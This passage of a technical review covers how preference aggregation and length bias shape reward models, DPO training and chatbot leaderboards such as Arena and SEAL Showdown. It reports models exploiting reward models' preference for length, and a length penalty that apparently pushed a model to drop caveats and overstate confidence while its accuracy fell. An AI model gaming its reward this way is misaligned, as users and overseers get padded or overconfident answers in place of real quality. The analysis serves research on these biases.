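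This matters for length because raters usually compare answers from a language model, which tends to produce many variants of the same answer. Some differ only in how wordy they are. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. It requires a measure of how similar two answers are, so someone has to decide whether a padded answer counts as a duplicate.

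*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a defence of RLHF against the charge that it ignores majorities. Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF does respect majority preferences if a single rater labels each comparison. One explanation is that with one vote per pair, every contest ends 1–0, so an answer that wins all its contests also has the highest possible win rate. But the majority in each contest is then just one rater. In the length example, a random rater would pick the shorter answer in 40% of contests, so the recorded winner could easily differ from the answer most readers prefer.

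### Maximal lotteries and other rules

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a rule from voting theory. A lottery assigns each possible answer a probability of being given. It is maximal if readers prefer an answer drawn from it to one drawn from any other lottery at least half the time on average.

If one answer beats every other answer head to head, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. Otherwise, it picks at random among several. Suppose a third of readers rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated this case, RLHF settled on one arbitrary option, while training based on maximal lotteries gave each option about a third of the time. Their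 method also kept choosing the majority's favourite colour after they added the third colour.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback. This method uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, so it doesn't need a single score for each answer. It trains the language model to win these comparisons against versions of itself. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the link between this method and maximal lotteries as established.

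Maximal lotteries also have a better worst-case guarantee. Halpern and colleagues compare the highest mean utility that any model could achieve with the mean utility that a rule delivers. When raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the ratio between the two depends on η, which measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the ratio for the Borda winner can be about η or more. For maximal lotteries it is at most about η/2, and no rule that relies on one anonymous vote per rater can guarantee better.

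But this doesn't help readers who want short answers in the 40/60 example. The long answer beats both of the others, so the maximal lottery would always choose it, compared with 93% of the time under RLHF. Preferences about length may often produce a single winner like this. If every reader has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal, the majority's preferences can't form a cycle, apart from ties. The answer preferred by the reader with the median ideal length then wins. Maximal lotteries would replace one uniform length with another, and the mixing that makes them attractive would rarely happen.

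*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to reflect the sizes of the groups that hold different preferences. Taken literally, this would give the long answer 60% of the time and the short one 40%. If the model has no information about who is asking, each group would often get the other's answer. Only 52% of readers would get their favourite, compared with 60% if everyone got the long answer. Mean utility would be 0.64, slightly above the 0.60 for always giving the long answer but well below the 0.86 for always giving the medium one. Giving every reader their favourite would raise mean utility to 1, but the reward model would need information about who is reading.

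## Why do trained models tend to write long answers, and does correcting for length help?

Raters choose the longer of two answers only slightly more often than the shorter one, but reward models learn to use length as an easy cue, and training then favors longer answers much more strongly than the raters did. Correcting for length can shorten the answers but sometimes reduces accuracy, and a correction for the average preference can't suit all readers when they want different lengths.

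### How a slight lean becomes a strong pressure

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this process in three collections of preference pairs. WebGPT contains people's judgments of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack labels technical answers by their upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions to be unhelpful. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on each collection.

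| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward model's score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to longer answers | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
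| Win rate over the starting model, trained with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, even though people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. This was possible because the model had learned little else. It picked the chosen answer only 61.5% of the time, so most of the variation in its scores could come from length. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models during training. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

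Reinforcement learning then raised the scores in the easiest way, by making answers longer. To measure how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, scores for answers of the same length hardly rose. They rose more on Stack, possibly because answers there were already close to the length limit.

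In the best-known result, shown in the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a target length and lower scores to shorter or longer ones. Training on this formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement.

The win rates came from language models simulating human raters, which may be biased towards longer answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length apparently made the model more descriptive as well as wordier.

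DPO has the same problem. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. Few of the training pairs contained answers that long, so the data gave little indication of whether raters would still like them.

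Repeated training makes the drift worse. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) examined training in which a model wrote new answers each round, and either its own implied scores or an outside reward model determined which were preferred. The features that these preferences rewarded moved further and further from those in the original human data, because each round started from the previous round's bias.

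### Current reward models

Newer reward models are more accurate, and some now penalize length. Two studies tested this by changing an answer's length while trying to keep the rest the same.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it. They then had GPT-4o undo the exaggeration, so that both versions of each answer had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair.

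The reward models scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time and the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time. The preference for lists was mostly harmless, because people shared it. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three raters in 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. These averages don't isolate length, and comparing a reward model with the majority counts it as wrong whenever it agrees with the minority.

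Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used school arithmetic problems, where an answer's correctness doesn't depend on taste. For each problem they collected a concise correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A language model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

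| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after Fein and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The oldest model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, so its 83.7% score reflects a preference for long text. The four newer models are biased against long text, and AllenAI's did little better than chance when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

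It's hard to defend scoring a wrong solution above a right one because the right one is wordy. Still, a reader could reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes.

The newer models don't penalize length on every kind of request. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same general request. It was between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models, 0.17 for DeBERTa and −0.06 for AllenAI's model. So a reward model can favour longer answers to open-ended requests and still penalize length in arithmetic.

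### LLM judges compared with people

LLM judges seem to prefer longer answers more than people do. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 usually agreed when the person had chosen the longer answer, but often picked the longer one when the person had chosen the shorter. On a measure based on the difference in agreement between these two cases, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

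That measure overstates the gap between judges and people. Suppose a person and a judge each pick the longer answer 60% of the time, but otherwise at random. They will agree in 60% of the cases where the person chose the longer answer and 40% of the cases where the person chose the shorter, a difference of 0.2, even though both pick the longer answer equally often. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer better evidence, because the answers in each of their pairs differ mainly in one feature. The three judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed most from people on length and vagueness.

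### Penalties and balanced data

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score:

corrected score = score − λ × (length in tokens / 100)

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 4, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs 2 extra points to end up with the same score.

When Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this penalty on WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred the penalized model's answers to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

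They also tried balancing the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above guessing, and on RLCD its scores depended on length almost as much as before.

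Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs instead of removing them. They rewrote rejected answers to be wordier and trained reward models to score the wordier versions below the chosen answers. The models' disagreement with the human majority over length fell by 3.4 percentage points. The same method reduced disagreement over vagueness by 22.8 points, but slightly increased it over lists and flattery, which the models had not previously favoured more than people did.

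### Regressing length out of the score

A second approach is to estimate how much of the score comes from length and remove it. The developer scores a large set of answers, fits a line or curve that predicts score from length, and subtracts the predicted score from each actual score.

Correcting for length can create a bias against longer answers, because answers to different prompts differ in both length and score for reasons unrelated to padding. Suppose two answers to a factual question have 30 and 130 words and both score 2, while two answers to an essay question have 300 and 400 words and both score 5. Within each question, length makes no difference to the score. But a line fitted to all four points rises by about 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting this trend from the scores puts the longer answer to each question about 1 point below the shorter one, even though the two originally scored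 the same.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which fits a curve to scores and lengths. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. On general requests, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But selection and training compare answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the four newer models, the correlation among answers to the same prompt ended up negative.

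The practical harm was mostly small. On general requests, the corrected choices won between 48% and 51% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones. On arithmetic, the rate at which AllenAI's model picked a correct answer fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Huang and colleagues' own tests were more favourable. Using the corrected scores for DPO raised a length-adjusted win rate by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points.

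Fein and colleagues correct for verbosity inside the reward model (last column of the table above). They average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) over verbose answers and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents verbosity, and they remove that component from every answer's activations before the model computes its score. For the newer models this recovered much of the accuracy lost on verbose solutions, while accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

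It also did better than Huang and colleagues' method at picking the best of 64 answers, although the researchers were testing their own method against a rival. On general requests, the choices improved for four of the five reward models and got worse for AllenAI's. On arithmetic, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

Developers can correct a finished reward model for features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

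### Adding a length term to DPO

Because DPO has no separate score to correct, Park and colleagues changed the objective behind it. They start by subtracting a penalty for length, so that the developer maximizes

average score − α × length − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The same rearrangement as in ordinary DPO then gives

score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + α × length + constant

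Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula adds one term to ordinary DPO, α × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer).

At the start of training the new and old probabilities are equal, so ordinary DPO gives the chosen answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. With the length term added and α at 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used for dialogue, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer gets a chance of σ(1), or 73%. This prediction is closer to the rater's actual choice, so the pair changes the model less. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, its chance is 27%, and the pair initially changes the model nearly three times as much as the pair with the longer chosen answer. The term therefore shifts influence from raters who preferred the longer answer to those who preferred the shorter one.

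The corrected models wrote answers much closer in length to the starting model's. Park and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher at equal length, with GPT-4 as the judge, but that figure compares runs with different values of β. With β held at 0.05, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues call the decreases on summaries statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one was significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, its bias may explain some of the drop.

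*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes an answer's probability, to reduce length's influence on training. It reports that answers became 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A correction that shortens answers as intended can also have other effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an accurate recent reward model and the simple penalty described above, setting λ to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each setting with four random seeds, then tested the resulting models on questions unrelated to length.

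| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean confidence the model stated in those answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers on a multiple-choice exam | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the heaviest length penalty, answers were 17% shorter, but the model got far more trivia questions wrong and its stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty left its error rate and confidence at about the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice exam would have missed the problem.

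Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this effect, in which suppressing one bias moves the pressure to another. Their explanation is that caveats add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already give them lower scores. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A model trained with a length penalty could therefore increase its reward in two ways by dropping its caveats.

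This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, which seems too little to explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, and the researchers didn't check whether the reward model was rewarding confidence during the run. The penalty may have damaged the model's recall of facts in some other way. Results also varied a lot across the four seeds, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy at λ = 8. The study used only one language model and one reward model.

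Penalising length might also encourage flattery by favouring responses that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged in the wrong by other readers. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, presumably because disagreement needs some explaining. In the training experiment, however, the model's tendency to give in to a user's objection didn't change significantly.

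The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has worked, even if the tester knows how good each answer is. Training produces new answers that depend on the starting model, so the same corrected reward model can improve one starting model and harm another. Developers therefore have to use the corrected scores to train a model, or at least to select answers, and then measure several features of the result. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough of these measurements to rule out substitution.

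### The part of the preference that no average correction can reach

All these corrections treat the preference for length as a single quantity to be reduced. But readers have different length weights, and the weight of reader i can be written as

b + b_i

where b is the average over all readers and b_i is the personal part, which averages zero. Pooled training learns roughly b, because the personal parts cancel out.

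Suppose half the readers give length a weight of +3 and half give it a weight of −1. The average is +1, and subtracting it leaves +2 and −2. The score is now neutral on length, although every reader still prefers either longer or shorter answers.

Whether the subtraction helps depends on why the average is 1. If raters gave the extra point only because long answers look thorough, the readers' real preferences are +2 and −2, and a neutral score is the best single compromise, though it is still off by 2 for every reader. If the average reflects real taste, the preferences are +3 and −1. The uncorrected score was off by 2 for both groups, while the neutral score is off by 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The mean squared error therefore rises from 4 to 5. In general, subtracting an average of b that reflects real taste raises this error by b².

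In PRISM, the average length weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. Replacing the average with zero would leave that spread unchanged. If the whole average were real taste, the replacement would nearly triple the mean squared error, from 0.029 to 0.082. If none of it were, zero would be the right setting. The truth is probably in between, since extra length in PRISM's short answers was often useful.

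A heavier length penalty moves the compromise towards readers who want short answers, as the newer reward models seem to have done for arithmetic, but readers still differ just as much in the length they prefer.

Some methods let the correction depend on the request. Lamparth and colleagues describe one by Bu and colleagues, which learns from each prompt how much length should count. An LLM judge preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected model's in 28%, with the rest tied. Its answers were also shorter. This could address some of the variation in preferred length between conversations.

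Kim and colleagues try to keep the original mix of preferences instead of neutralizing it. They use GPT-4o to guess which qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, decided each human choice, then train a classifier to assign qualities to new requests in the same overall proportions. During training, they give the model the assigned qualities as instructions. This reduced the growth in length, although they hadn't designed it for that purpose. But the classifier receives only the request, so two people who ask the same question get the same assignment, even if one wants two sentences and the other wants a page.

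## What do preference leaderboards hide?

A preference leaderboard scores whole language models, much as a reward model scores single answers. It combines many people's votes into one number per model, so readers with opposite tastes count towards the same score. Companies advertise their rankings, and developers consult them when choosing a model. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. In 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

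### From votes to a ranking

Arena shows a user two answers to the same prompt without naming the models that wrote them, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. It turns battles into scores by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per answer, then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their battles. With a 10-point lead it wins 51.4%, so the lower-ranked model still wins almost half the time.

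According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. A thousand votes leave a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so Arena now shows the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow beside each model's rank.

The range of ranks a leaderboard gives a model covers only sampling error. If half the voters love the model's chatty style and the other half hate it, more votes will still narrow the range to one or two places near the middle.

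### Style control

In 2024, some users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether length and formatting were responsible. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

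Here β_A and β_B are the models' own strength scores. The list z holds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the weights γ measure how much each difference affects the vote. The length difference is divided by the total length, (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The two necklace answers, at 356 and 53 words, would give 0.74. Arena then normalizes these values so that the weights are comparable.

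The formula gives each model its own strength, so the length weight comes mainly from battles in which a model's answer is longer or shorter than usual for that model. The adjusted leaderboard lists only the strengths, which amounts to predicting which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

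An earlier correction of this kind came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version in 2024, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, gives its measure of length as

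tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences)

Beyond a certain point, extra words barely change AlpacaEval's length adjustment. The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's scores still rewarded length at the time, so AlpacaEval's judge had presumably been favouring long answers even more than Arena's human voters did.

Li and colleagues warn that their method can't fully separate style from quality. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute the improvement to length. A model whose answers are long because its users need long answers would then score lower than it should. They planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length properly.

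### Llama 4 and the effect of tone

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. But the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the model people could download. The experimental version's answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. It also released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review. When Arena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked about 30 places lower.

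The same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to emojis and tone. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) through neutral (calm and factual) to very positive (excited and highly encouraging). The table gives their estimated weights, first with all features in the regression and then with only emojis and tone.

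| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Headings | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

With a weight of 0.238 on length, an answer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^0.238, or 1.27, when it is one standard deviation longer than its rival on the normalized scale. If two models were otherwise equally strong, the one with the longer answers would win 56% of their battles, as if it were rated about 41 points higher. The weight on headings is equivalent to about 5 points.

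With these adjustments, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Cheerful answers did better, but the weights on cheerfulness shrank by a third or more when the regression also included length and formatting, so some of the apparent benefit came from cheerful answers being longer or better formatted.

Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This figure exaggerates the effect of tone, because the models that write cheerfully may also be better in other ways. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* suggests that this happens when users ask for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, a single weight for very negative tone combines the preferences of people who requested an insult with those of people who didn't, and its near-zero value doesn't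 reflect what either group wants.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A company that wants a score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. But companies can still test several anonymous variants first. A company that tests five personalities and releases the most popular one is still optimizing for the average taste of Arena's voters.

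### How much the ranking depends on the adjustment

A second leaderboard shows more clearly how much style control can matter. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask the user to compare the current model's next answer with one from another, hidden model. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

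Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and the time an answer took to load. The table shows how the ranks of five models changed.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
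| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Which model ranks first depends on what the leaderboard adjusts for. The two Gemini models wrote long answers and fell when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text, so it gained four places when Scale AI adjusted only for formatting. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that they associated the wait with careful thought, but slow models may have written better answers in ways the regression didn't account for.

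### One style effect for every voter

Style control uses the same γ for every voter. It can remove longer answers' average advantage, but it doesn't show whether voters agree about length. Arena's emoji weight of −0.004, for example, could mean that nobody cares about emojis, or that half the voters like them and half dislike them equally.

The PRISM results give a rough idea of how much a leaderboard could hide. In PRISM, the standard deviation of people's length weights was about three quarters of the average weight. If Arena's voters differ to the same degree, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 41 points on average, but the gain ranges from 11 to 72 points among the middle two thirds of voters. For comparison, only 19 points separated first and second place on SEAL Showdown in September 2025. PRISM's answers were much shorter than Arena's, so these figures are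 more an illustration than an estimate. Still, they suggest that ordinary differences in taste could reorder the top of a leaderboard even after an adjustment for the average preference.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that in August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added two terms to the regression for a new kind of battle that begins partway through a conversation. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of models from the same company as the earlier answers.

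In principle, Arena could add terms for different kinds of voter in the same way, but the main difficulty is a lack of data about them. On SEAL Showdown, about 60% of users took part in three battles or fewer, far too few to estimate their taste in length. Arena also throws out votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considers their votes arbitrary. This makes sense for people who click at random, but depending on how Arena defines "anomalous", it might also exclude someone who consistently prefers the answer that most people reject.

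### Rankings by age

If individuals vote too rarely to compare, groups may still provide enough votes. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared groups' votes on HUMAINE, a leaderboard of 28 models. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose the better model overall and on four specific qualities.

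Its version of the Bradley–Terry formula allows for ties and gives each model an adjustment for the voter's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The formula includes all three adjustments at once to help identify which characteristic explains a preference shared by, say, young Democrats. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the results to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best model. But rankings differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or older. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older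 people, and came first in the older group in both countries.

A shift of 2.8 places is moderate, since the average would be about 9 if age groups ranked the 28 models at random. Some of the 2.8 is noise. A typical group made about 2,000 comparisons, so each model appeared in roughly 140 of them, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect all three kinds of group about equally, because Petrova and colleagues kept the groups to similar sizes. Judging by the shifts for politics and ethnicity, noise alone could therefore produce a shift of at most roughly 1.5 places, and the shift for age is almost twice that.

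This is decent evidence that age groups prefer different models, but weaker evidence that they prefer different styles. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have wanted help with different things, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

Other results hint that style had a lot of influence. Participants called a tie on communication style in only 17% to 20% of comparisons, but on task performance in 32% of comparisons among the youngest group and 39% among the oldest. An LLM judge also rated 92.6% of the conversations as achieving what the user wanted, and when both models do that, people have little besides style to base a choice on.

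Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to this kind of demographically balanced sample. The company therefore benefits from a finding that such samples matter. It has published the dataset, so others can check the analysis.

The age result matters more for leaderboards whose voters are mostly young. The median age of SEAL Showdown users was 31, only 7.4% were 55 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a college degree. If HUMAINE is right, a ranking based on those users would misrank some models for older people, however many votes it included.

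### Does each user have a different ranking?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compares model rankings based on one user's votes alone with the ranking based on everyone's votes. The data come from an early public collection of Arena votes, in which 115 of 13,383 users had taken part in at least 25 battles. Each of those 115 users has a separate ranking of up to 20 models.

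Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models twice, once with the Bradley–Terry formula and once with Elo, a rating system from chess. Under Elo, every model starts with the same rating and gains or loses up to 32 points per battle, depending on how surprising the result was. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 by Bradley–Terry and 0.43 by Elo, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The researchers conclude that overall rankings are "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

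Each user provided too little data to support this. The 115 users submitted an average of 59 prompts each. With two models per battle and 20 models in total, each model appeared about six times per user. A win rate based on six battles has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, or about 140 points on Arena's scale. Even if the users all had the same taste, their individual rankings would differ greatly.

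A rough calculation shows how different. Suppose everyone agrees on the models' true scores, which have a standard deviation of 100 points. With noise of 140 points, the expected correlation between a user's estimated scores and the true ones is

100 / √(100² + 140²) ≈ 0.58

For a user with only 25 battles, the noise rises to about 220 points and the expected correlation falls to 0.41. Ties would lower both expected correlations. The observed average correlation of 0.43 by Elo is about what a population with a single shared taste might produce. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 150 points, the expected correlations would be 0.73 and 0.56, and some of the gap between these and the observed average could reflect real differences in taste.

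The correlation of 0.04 is stranger. Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so a difference in taste can't explain why the other method gives 0.43. Bradley–Terry scores are unstable with so few battles. A model that wins every battle has no finite score, because a higher score always fits its wins better. A model with a 70% chance of winning each battle will win three in a row about a third of the time, so unbeaten models must have been common. But even unstable scores should usually place a model that keeps winning above one that keeps losing, so a correlation near zero probably means that something went wrong in the fitting.

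Gârbacea and colleagues instead attribute the gap to Bradley–Terry picking up individual taste better, and to Elo smoothing that taste towards the overall ranking. However, each user's Elo ratings came only from that user's votes, and every model started with the same rating. Elo's small updates keep a user's ratings close together, but they don't pull them towards the overall ranking.

The study's significance tests only test whether the average correlation differs from zero. The useful comparison is with simulated users who all share one taste. A researcher could keep each user's actual list of battles and draw the winners at random, using the probabilities implied by the overall scores. Doing this a thousand times, and ranking the models again from each set of simulated votes, would show what correlation to expect from noise alone. A result of about 0.43 would mean the real votes contain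 no evidence of personal rankings, while 0.7 would mean they contain a good deal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu ran this kind of check on the PRISM ratings.

Another good test would be to set aside each user's last ten battles and see whether the overall ranking or the user's own ranking better predicts those votes. With six appearances per model, the overall ranking might well predict them better, even for users with unusual tastes.

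Gârbacea and colleagues also trained a model to predict users' Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than if it had predicted the average for everyone. The true improvement is likely smaller, because the model had 778 inputs per user but only 97 users to learn from, and the researchers chose its design using the same 18 users they tested it on.

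### Judges that pick winners where people split

LLM judges now produce many rankings without any human votes. To see how these judges handle disagreement, Zhang and colleagues had one compare pairs of answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using instructions from Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark built from Arena prompts. The table shows how often the judge named a winner instead of a tie.

| How human raters judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
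|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Each answer significantly better for at least one rater | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs on which people disagreed as about pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less decisive overall about pairs on which people disagreed, but not about those on which they disagreed most.

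Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call diverging pairs a tie. That's debatable, because when three raters out of four prefer one answer, naming it the winner is a fair summary. The bigger problem is that naming a winner hides the margin. If 55% of readers prefer the longer answer on a certain kind of prompt, a wordy model will win 55% of human votes on those prompts, but a consistent judge that sides with the majority will pick it every time. The judge turns a small average preference into a large lead, much as training turns a small lead in the reward into a habit.

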